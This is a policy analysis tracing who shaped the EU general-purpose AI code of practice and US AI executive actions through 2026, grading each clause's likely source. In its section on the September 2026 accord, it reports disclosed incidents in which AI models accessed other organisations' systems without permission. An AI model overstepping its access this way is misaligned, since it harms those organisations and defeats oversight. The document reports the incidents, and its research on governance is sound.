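A public consultation drew 427 submissions before the writing began in October 2024. Participants had until 28 November to comment on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked them which working groups they belonged to and which sections they wanted to discuss. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out in December, with comments due by 15 January. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose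 AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, reports 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

They could also speak at working group meetings. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that Catelijne Muller presented the Dutch organisation's views there several times and that ALLAI "actively contributed" to the safety chapter. This documents ALLAI's access to the drafters but doesn't connect ALLAI to any particular measure.

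The December draft is the most useful for tracing where provisions came from, because it has boxes explaining what changed and why. But the boxes identify commenters only by category, such as "providers" (the companies that develop the models) or "stakeholders", so they would not show whether SaferAI, The Future Society or the Future of Life Institute persuaded the drafters to change a measure.

### The nine drafters

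*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) describes the backgrounds of the nine chairs and vice-chairs. Siméon Campos runs SaferAI, a nonprofit that advises governments and companies on managing AI risks.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute |
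| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge, a co-founder of the UK institute |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Anka Reuel, Stanford University; Markus Anderljung, Center for Governance of AI |

Anderljung is the clearest safety advocate of the nine, because his employer advises on the risks of advanced AI. Ziosi and Privitera are borderline cases, like Bengio, because they combined research with public work on AI risk. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had worked on technology policy much more broadly.

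Anderljung's group was responsible for external assessment, incident reporting and publication, so a safety advocate is a documented co-author of the wording on all three. This is stronger evidence than exists for almost any clause in the American laws. But the AI Office appointed the drafters as individuals, and no public record shows which of them wrote a given sentence or whether any consulted an employer.

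Bengio and a researcher from Anderljung's institute had also reviewed California's Working Group report. This overlap does little to show whether a movement placed its people in both processes. Campos offers a simpler explanation, that few people know much about managing the risks of frontier AI. An office looking for such specialists would probably have found some of the same people without any lobbying.

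### What the AI Act had already settled

The drafters did not choose all of their subjects. Article 55 of the AI Act gives companies whose models pose systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

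The other relevant articles are 53, which covers documentation, copyright and transparency, and 56, which covers codes of practice. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* presents the transparency and copyright chapters as a way to comply with Article 53, and the safety chapter as a way to comply with Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the articles behind each of the safety chapter's ten commitments.

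The code would therefore have included some version of evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity no matter who wrote it. The drafters had more choice over details that Article 55 leaves out, such as risk tiers, outside evaluators and publication. The Act's explanatory recitals mention risk-management policies and external testing, but only as examples of what companies might do.

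The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, was among those who urged legislators to add some. Legislators did so over the next two years, during which the release of ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, which suited European developers such as Mistral, but the compromise reached that December kept binding duties for the most capable models, now in Article 55. The institute asked for such rules early, but legislators had an obvious reason to write them anyway, so the institute is only a possible source of Article 55.

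### Five measures in four versions

| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed systemic risks | Six | Five | Four | Four, plus others to consider |
| Outside evaluation before release | Expected for all covered models | Only for new risks, or if the company lacked expertise | Required unless the model was "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or no evaluator is available |
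| Incident reports | Incidents and near misses, with no fixed deadline | Incidents; near misses only encouraged | Incidents, "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Risk thresholds | Tiers of severity, one of them "intolerable" | An unacceptable tier for every risk | Acceptance criteria set in advance | Measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities |
| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, but system cards could replace model reports | Information needed to assess or reduce risks | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risks |

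The March entry for listed risks relies on METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, the sample policy based on that draft. The framework has sections on four known risks.

### The dispute over the list of risks

The six risks in the November draft were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Much of the wording came from the AI Act. Recital 110 refers to discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies" and to threats to "democratic values and human rights", and both phrases appear almost unchanged in the draft's list.

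Recital 110 attributes its own list of risks to "international approaches", and its wording closely follows the code of conduct that the G7 governments adopted in October 2023 under their Hiroshima Process. The December draft names the G7 code first among the international documents its drafters used to decide which risks to include. The Act is therefore the documented source of most of the EU code's list, and the G7 code is a probable source of the Act's list. A safety group might have influenced the G7, but the EU code's drafters did not need an advocate to tell them about biological weapons or models that copy themselves.

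In December the drafters made automated AI research part of the risk of losing human oversight. They kept discrimination as a risk, but added that it did not cover lawful free expression or intentional misuse of a model. By March, discrimination was no longer one of the risks that every company had to address.

Rights groups objected that assessing threats to fundamental rights was becoming optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It said the main losses were transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on people and society, said that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and that the safeguards had been "considerably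 diluted from the first draft".

The final text partly meets these objections. Samwald and colleagues list four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and environmental damage. They then decide which of these are systemic.

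Companies can't ignore discrimination, but they can consider it and conclude that it isn't a systemic risk. They must judge the main four systemic risks by measurable tiers, but they may use other criteria for any other systemic risk they find if tiers would be unsuitable. The definition of manipulation still touches on discrimination, since it mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics".

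CAIDP and other rights groups may have helped keep the longer list in the code. But the December draft had already required companies to consider privacy and other fundamental rights, so the groups did not introduce the idea in March.

No public record shows who wanted discrimination taken off the main list. Companies had a motive, since a shorter list means less testing. Even without lobbying, the drafters had a legal reason to remove it. The Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants. The chairs and vice-chairs called this limit the core of the definition in a closing statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

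The same reasoning suits a safety advocate who wants companies to concentrate on catastrophe, but the claim that safety groups got discrimination removed is unsupported. No safety group has published a request to remove it, and a group could want more work on biological weapons without wanting less on discrimination.

### Outside evaluators

Under the first draft, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not yet provide for such audits. Recital 114 says testing can be internal or external.

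According to the December draft, companies objected that there were still few qualified evaluators, that outside assessments could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure might turn into a system of official approval before release. Other commenters wanted stricter rules. The drafters limited the duty to cases where a company could not show that its model added no new risk, or lacked the expertise to assess it. They gave the companies' concerns as a reason for the change, so the companies are a documented source of the exemptions.

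The March draft made external assessment the default again. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves. Industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

In the final text, a company can release a model without an outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Companies must also let some outside evaluators study versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

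*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, an expert survey published in December 2024, would have helped anyone arguing for the stricter rule. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. The survey came out too late to be the source of the November clause, but it might have encouraged the drafters to restore the duty in March.

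Safety groups may have prompted that reversal. METR and RAND both took part in the drafting, according to Campos, and METR is itself an outside evaluator. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has broader concerns, also wanted outside assessment. Since both kinds of group supported it, its survival is poor evidence of either's influence.

### Incident deadlines copied from another part of the Act

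The November draft required companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. In December the drafters only encouraged reports of near misses, and explained that the earlier version had been inconsistent about them. Commenters were "positive" about the reporting duty as a whole and mainly wanted more detail.

The final text supplies that detail. A company must send its first report within a fixed number of days of learning that its model was involved:

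| Type of incident | Deadline in the code | Deadline in Article 73 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | None specifically |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, not general-purpose models. It is still at least a probable source of the code's deadlines. Both set the same three deadlines for the same three kinds of harm, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as the drafters cite Article 73 elsewhere in the chapter.

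The five-day deadline must have come from somewhere else. It requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. Safety advocates wanted this in California but failed to keep it. The deadline may have come from them, from the drafters themselves, or from any cybersecurity specialist who commented.

### Risk tiers and RAND's security levels

Several details in the early drafts came from company policies and the Seoul commitments. The November draft required at least one tier at which a risk would be "intolerable", the word governments and companies had used in Seoul. It also suggested testing a model after "every four-fold increase in effective compute", which was Anthropic's interval. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had chosen different multiples, so that example probably came from Anthropic.

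By July the drafters had dropped both the word and the number. Companies now choose when to test, based on time, computing power or other factors. Someone who compared only the final text with Anthropic's policy would miss this connection.

SaferAI might have influenced the chapter's structure. Campos says that SaferAI had published a framework combining AI companies' practices with traditional risk management, and that the code "largely improved upon" it. The code has companies follow a similar cycle of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them if they aren't. But Campos also points out that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use much the same steps, so the structure may not have come from SaferAI. Campos does not claim that SaferAI wrote any of the text.

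RAND's influence is much easier to trace. The March draft required companies to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and linked to the RAND report that defines it, *Securing AI Model Weights*. SL3 is the third of five security levels. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues cite the report only as an example of relevant guidance and let companies set their own security goal. The goal must still cover "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

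RAND's report describes the same class of attacker in nearly the same terms, with the budget in dollars. Campos also considers the final requirement essentially security level three. RAND is the documented source of the goal in the March draft and a probable source of the glossary's wording. As with Biden's order, RAND is a borderline case of a safety group.

### One commentator's requests and what became of them

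Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published detailed comments on the December draft in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He had written his comments on the first draft with Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047. The table compares some of Brundage's requests with later versions of the code.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Scrap the numerical targets for engineering time spent on safety tests | The March draft dropped all numerical targets |
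| Ask companies what goals they give their models | Companies must send the AI Office a specification of the principles a model should follow |
| Let companies reuse documents they have already published | Companies can refer to information they have already given the AI Office |
| Don't ask for forecasts of future capabilities | Companies must estimate when they will pass their highest risk tier so far |
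| Update the code every quarter | The drafters recommended regular reviews, such as every two years |
| Let assessors work inside a company for a week in place of some paperwork | Not adopted |

The targets would have required companies to spend 75% as many engineering hours on tests for the most serious risks as on their largest project outside safety. Brundage thought this would force a company to nearly double its engineering staff or cut its other work dramatically. Companies also had strong reasons to object, and the drafters removed far more than he had asked, so he is only a possible source of the change.

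If Brundage had publicised only the first three requests, he might have looked like one of the code's main authors. The other three suggest instead that he was just one of several hundred commenters and sometimes agreed with the drafters. A safety group's list of successes would need the same check against its failures.

### Why companies publish only summaries

The first draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. In December the drafters revised this "following provider feedback" that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. They allowed more redactions and accepted system cards, the documents companies often publish with new models, as a substitute.

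The March draft limited publication further, to what was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final text keeps that condition and requires only a summary. A company doesn't have to publish even a summary of its framework if all of its models are about as safe as earlier ones.

Companies are the documented source of the December change and probably a source of the later cuts, which went in the direction they had asked for. The code is weaker on public transparency than SB 53, which requires large developers to publish the framework itself. The AI Office does get the full framework and nearly complete model reports, so regulators receive more information than the public. CAIDP had asked for more public transparency, but the drafters reduced it.

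### Did large companies have privileged access?

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) confirms that companies had a separate channel, saying that model providers would get "dedicated workshops", as would representatives of the member states. The chairs also planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and businesses that build on the models, but these were for the last round of drafting. Campos counted more than ten workshops with providers over the whole process.

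The Act allows for this difference. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Talking to the companies also made practical sense, since a voluntary code has little effect if they refuse to sign it. Most of the leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta did not.

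The explanations in the December draft show that companies often won changes. The drafters cited providers' concerns when they limited external assessments and loosened the publication rules. They also let companies submit model reports at release rather than before it, because providers feared an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval. The drafters credited other commenters with some additions, such as a fuller account of whistleblowers' rights. But by March, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote, the whistleblower protections had been "seemingly stripped back".

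It is harder to show that the workshops were decisive, because companies could have sent the same objections through the survey. The restored duty to use outside evaluators also counts against the idea that companies controlled the text. Companies opposed that duty in December and again in March, but it is still in the final version.

Brundage expected some people to call the code tyrannical and others to say it had caved in to industry, and he placed himself in between. He thought the feedback process was working "reasonably well" and that the second draft had reduced the faults of both kinds, where the code was too strict and where it was too lenient. He also estimated that a large company with a serious safety programme would need no more than three extra employees to comply, not counting the staffing targets that the drafters later removed. If he was right, the companies exaggerated the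 burden when they complained about it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute identified a broader form of company influence. It said the March draft "largely draws on" companies' existing safety practices and their earlier international promises. Companies could have this kind of influence without attending a workshop, because the drafters could read their policies online.

### Splitting "civil society influence"

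Safety groups and rights groups both count as civil society, but they had different results. The dangers that most worry safety groups stayed on the main list in every draft, while discrimination came off it. Counting them as one group would hide the rights groups' losses or credit rights groups with things they hadn't asked for.

| Measure | Best-supported source | Safety groups | Rights groups | Companies |
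|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | AI Act (documented) | Possible | Possible, for keeping the longer list | Possible, for removing discrimination |
| Outside evaluation | The drafters (documented) | Possible, for its return in March | Possible, for its return in March | Documented, for the December exemptions |
| Incident deadlines | Article 73 (probable) | Possible, for the five-day rule | Unsupported | Unsupported |
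| Risk tiers | Company policies and the Seoul text (probable) | Probable for the original idea, through METR | Unsupported | Probable |
| Publication | The drafters (documented) | Possible | Unsupported | Documented, for the December cuts |

The safety-group column covers outside lobbying and earlier proposals, but not the drafters' own work. If Anderljung were counted as a safety advocate, the wording on outside evaluation, incident reporting and publication would be graded "documented". If Bengio were counted too, that grade would also apply to the technical safeguards and the rules on when to stop developing a model.

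The survey responses could settle many of the remaining questions because they would show which groups asked for each change and when. The AI Office probably still has them. EU law lets residents request documents from the Commission, although the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or its own decision-making.

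## US executive actions under Trump: similar proposals and few drafting records

The EU code went through public drafts, with explanations for many of the changes. President Trump's White House has published very few drafts or explanations, because a president can issue a plan or an order without hearings, committee analyses or public drafts. The evidence about his main actions on advanced AI therefore consists mostly of press reports and of earlier proposals that resemble the final text. It points to government agencies and companies more often than to safety groups. Authorship is best documented for the September 2026 accord, which is attributed to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

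### The 2025 AI Action Plan and its public comments

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations for federal agencies. Most of it concerns data centres, exports and deregulation, but three short passages cover subjects that safety advocates care about. They call for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and control, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

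The administration had asked for public comments by mid-March and received more than 10,000. With that many comments, almost any recommendation will resemble something in one of them, and submitting a comment didn't by itself give anyone access to the drafters.

The one known drafter is Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047. He joined the White House science office in the spring of 2025 and has since described himself as the plan's primary staff drafter. He began working for the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the commenters, only after the plan came out, so that job is not evidence that the foundation influenced it.

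The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published *Developing an AI Action Plan* in 2025. The paper recommended that the government support the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, in evaluating models for national security risks. It also recommended that the institute test foreign models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. The Trump administration's plan included both kinds of testing. But the Biden administration had created the institute, and the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before the plan gave it this work. The documented source of the testing passage is therefore existing government practice.

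Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order and could have closed the institute too. The foundation and Anthropic both wanted to keep it, and comments from either might have helped it survive. But no public evidence shows that officials were about to close it or that a comment changed their minds.

The plan omits the foundation's boldest safety request, which was to restore the requirement in Biden's order to report on powerful models, but with a test of capabilities in place of the compute threshold. Only developers of models that significantly advanced the state of the art would have had to report. The plan did take up other subjects from the foundation's comment, including automated laboratories. The foundation had suggested that the Energy Department spend $20–40 million on these. The National Science Foundation has since announced a $400 million network of them, according to the Wilson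 Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The foundation's comment therefore matches the plan at least as closely on ordinary science policy as on catastrophic risk.

On interpretability, the closest match is with the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025), given to a House subcommittee that April, drew many of its recommendations from the institute's comment. It proposed a research effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project and suggested funding it from the defence budget, because the military also needs reliable models. The administration's plan gave its own research programme to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

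The military sponsor makes this match more specific than a shared interest in interpretability. The institute is a possible source, but DARPA had run a large programme on explainable AI several years earlier, so a drafter might have thought of the idea independently. The word "control" may have come from safety researchers, who use it for methods that stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, but it is also an ordinary word in military research.

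Earlier government policy is a probable source of the plan's passage on DNA screening. Biden's 2023 executive order had already tied federal life-science funding to screening, and Trump's May 2025 order on biological research directed the White House science office to revise the screening rules. The plan again relied on conditions for federally funded institutions. Safety groups are only a possible source, since many biosecurity specialists wanted the same thing.

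Among these commenters, the Future of Life Institute counts as a safety advocate. It asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, which went much further than the plan. The two think tanks are borderline. Fist described the Institute for Progress as dedicated to speeding up scientific progress and steering new technologies, while the Foundation for American Innovation wrote about catastrophic risk as well as power plants, chip exports and research grants. Anthropic and the other companies that commented are not safety advocates under this definition. Even if both think tanks counted, the tracings would remain "possible".

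### How the June 2026 order gives the government early access

Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with cybersecurity. Section 3, in the text published by the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities.
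2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality, security and intellectual property rules protect the model during this time.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix weaknesses early.

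Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. Commentators often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, for instance, says "before deployment".

### The drafting in May 2026

Some developers had agreed to early access before the order. According to EY, the accounting and consulting firm, the administration announced on 5 May that CAISI had made voluntary agreements with several leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the AI Safety Institute in 2024.

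Companies also had direct contact with the officials involved. The White House briefed them on its plan to review models, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating the departments that work on AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. The order lists the chief of staff among the people agencies must consult.

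Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of" America's lead in AI. EY reported that industry and some White House officials had raised concerns about innovation. One objection was that a future administration could easily make the voluntary procedure mandatory, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), which cited Politico.

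Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. The main known change cut the length of government access from 90 days to 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this a "minor win" for the technology industry and for David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Cooksey wrote that the order otherwise appeared to be "substantially the same as the earlier drafts". He works for a lobbying firm whose clients may want to hear that the dispute isn't over, but he and Defense One give the same number of days.

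Industry and its allies in the White House are therefore a probable source of the cut to 30 days. The clause against mandatory licensing is harder to trace. It addresses the objection that Politico reported, so the drafters might have added it in late May to satisfy critics. But if Cooksey is right that little changed, it was probably there already. The clause is also narrow. It means only that this section of the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so Congress or a later president could still require licences.

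### New cyber abilities or old proposals?

The order's opening section explains it in general terms, saying that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". A legal analysis on Mondaq said more specifically that new frontier models prompted the administration's change of direction. TechTarget (2026) expected the order to cover models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

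The timing favours this explanation. Safety advocates and others had been proposing since at least 2023 that governments test models before release, and the administration had spent its first year resisting such rules. The proposal can't by itself explain why the White House acted in May 2026, but the models' abilities had changed by then.

The order's contents also suggest that it did not start from a safety group's proposal. Advocates usually list biological weapons and loss of control among the main dangers, as the state laws and the EU code do, but the order mentions neither. Its benchmark measures cyber abilities, an intelligence agency applies it, and the surrounding sections cover patching government systems and prosecuting hackers. A drafter working from a safety group's proposal would probably have kept more of that group's concerns, although cyberattacks might also have been the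 only danger that everyone in the White House would accept as a reason to act.

Advocates could still have been a source of the idea of early government access. Officials alarmed by a new model would have looked for a response, and this one was already familiar. But they could have taken it from CAISI's agreements, which makes CAISI a probable source. The agreements and the order were only four weeks apart, so both might also have come from the same White House plan.

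The order uses a capability test, and the Foundation for American Innovation had earlier asked for benchmarks in place of compute thresholds in a 2025 comment. But the foundation wanted the benchmarks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and it wanted disclosure to be compulsory. Safety frameworks at several companies had also used capability tests since 2023, so the idea could have come from the foundation or from almost anyone who had read those frameworks.

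### Who wrote the September accord

Reporters found out much more about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. In the first report, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), a source familiar with the matter said the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing.

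Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarised the rest of Gold's account and a later one by Politico. Zuckerberg talked to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. He then sent round a draft before a White House lunch, and Huang helped win over other guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders came to the lunch, but their companies didn't sign the accord.

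Gold had three sources and Politico had five, all unnamed and perhaps overlapping, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg is therefore a probable author of the wording, but his authorship is not quite documented. He told reporters it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which is consistent with these accounts but doesn't show who wrote it. The accounts don't name anyone from a safety group.

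Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the signatory whose views are closest to the safety groups'. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down frontier development. His signature documents his support for the accord, which he called only "a start", but there is no report that he wrote or changed a clause.

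### Where the internal teams and outside auditors came from

The accord calls for what it terms four layers of controls and auditing, and Mascellino describes each. These layers closely resemble how large American companies already check their accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies have needed internal financial controls and a board committee of independent directors to oversee their auditors. Most large listed companies also have an internal audit department.

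| Layer of the accord | Equivalent in company accounting | Earlier example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment | Controls over financial reporting | Companies' safety frameworks |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit department | A 2023 proposal from the Center for Governance of AI |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | External auditor | SB 1047 |
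| An independent board committee | Audit committee | OpenAI's board committee on safety |

In 2023, three years before the accord, Jonas Schuett, a safety advocate at the Center for Governance of AI, published a version of the second layer when he argued that frontier developers needed an internal audit function. But Schuett was borrowing from corporate practice too, so his paper and the accord could match because both draw on the same older model. Zuckerberg and Huang run listed companies and would know that model well. Corporate auditing is probably a source of the four-layer structure, and Schuett's institute may be a source of the internal teams.

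Safety groups have a longer record on outside auditors, since the Future of Life Institute had asked for mandatory audits in SB 1047. The accord takes up outside auditing again, after California dropped it from SB 53, but on different terms. It has no penalties, whereas SB 1047 would have penalised dishonest auditors. A safety group may have made outside audits seem normal to the people at the lunch, but the only public evidence of influence is that the proposals are similar.

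Under the first layer, companies should make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This language has a more immediate explanation. Mascellino connects it to a run of incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Meta's came out in early August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, less than two months before Zuckerberg circulated his draft.

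Basu also treats the accord as Washington's response to these failures. The failures probably prompted the clause on unintended access, whoever worded it. Safety advocates had warned about such behaviour for years, but executives who had just had to disclose it already knew about the problem.

The December and January deadlines came out of a 3 December meeting between the six companies and officials from the administration's AI task force, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Besides forming teams and hiring auditors, the companies are to announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

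The announcement also changed the description of the auditors' job. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work, but the White House said they would "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. The dates, as a set, are documented as coming from the task force and the companies, but nobody has said which side proposed them or who chose the new description.

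### The clauses graded

| Clause | Best-supported source | Safety groups as a source |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan: testing of frontier models | Existing government institute (documented) | Possible |
| Action Plan: interpretability and control | None established | Possible |
| Action Plan: DNA screening | Earlier federal policy (probable) | Possible |
| Order 14409: early government access | CAISI's agreements (probable) | Possible |
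| Order 14409: 30 days instead of 90 | Industry and White House allies (probable) | Unsupported |
| Order 14409: classified cyber benchmark | None established | Possible, for testing abilities instead of counting compute |
| Order 14409: no mandatory licensing | None established; industry possible | Unsupported |
| Accord: internal controls | Zuckerberg's draft (probable) | Possible |
| Accord: internal teams | Zuckerberg's draft (probable) | Possible |
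| Accord: outside auditors | Zuckerberg's draft (probable) | Possible |
| Accord: board committees | Zuckerberg's draft (probable) | Unsupported |
| Accord: December and January dates | Task force and companies (documented) | Unsupported |

### The testing framework that the White House won't publish

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that three days later, the White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it publicly. Nolan wrote that smaller AI companies were unhappy, and that critics feared Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race".

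On 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the rules for reviewing frontier systems must be public and that the government should develop them openly. The group campaigns on AI policy generally and is a borderline safety advocate. The letter is slight evidence that its signatories did not help write the framework, since anyone consulted would have had less reason to complain about secrecy, though they might still have complained on behalf of others.

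In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Developers' involvement is documented, because the order told agencies to design the framework with them and the White House reviewed it with several of them. But outsiders can't compare the text with what developers or safety groups had asked for. Even a published version might leave out the threshold for a covered model, since the order classifies the benchmarking process.

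The missing drafts could take years to appear. Agencies may release some correspondence first, as with Biden's order. The public cannot request the White House's own files, including any copy of Zuckerberg's draft that officials kept, until January 2034, five years after Trump's term ends. Zuckerberg could publish his draft at any time.
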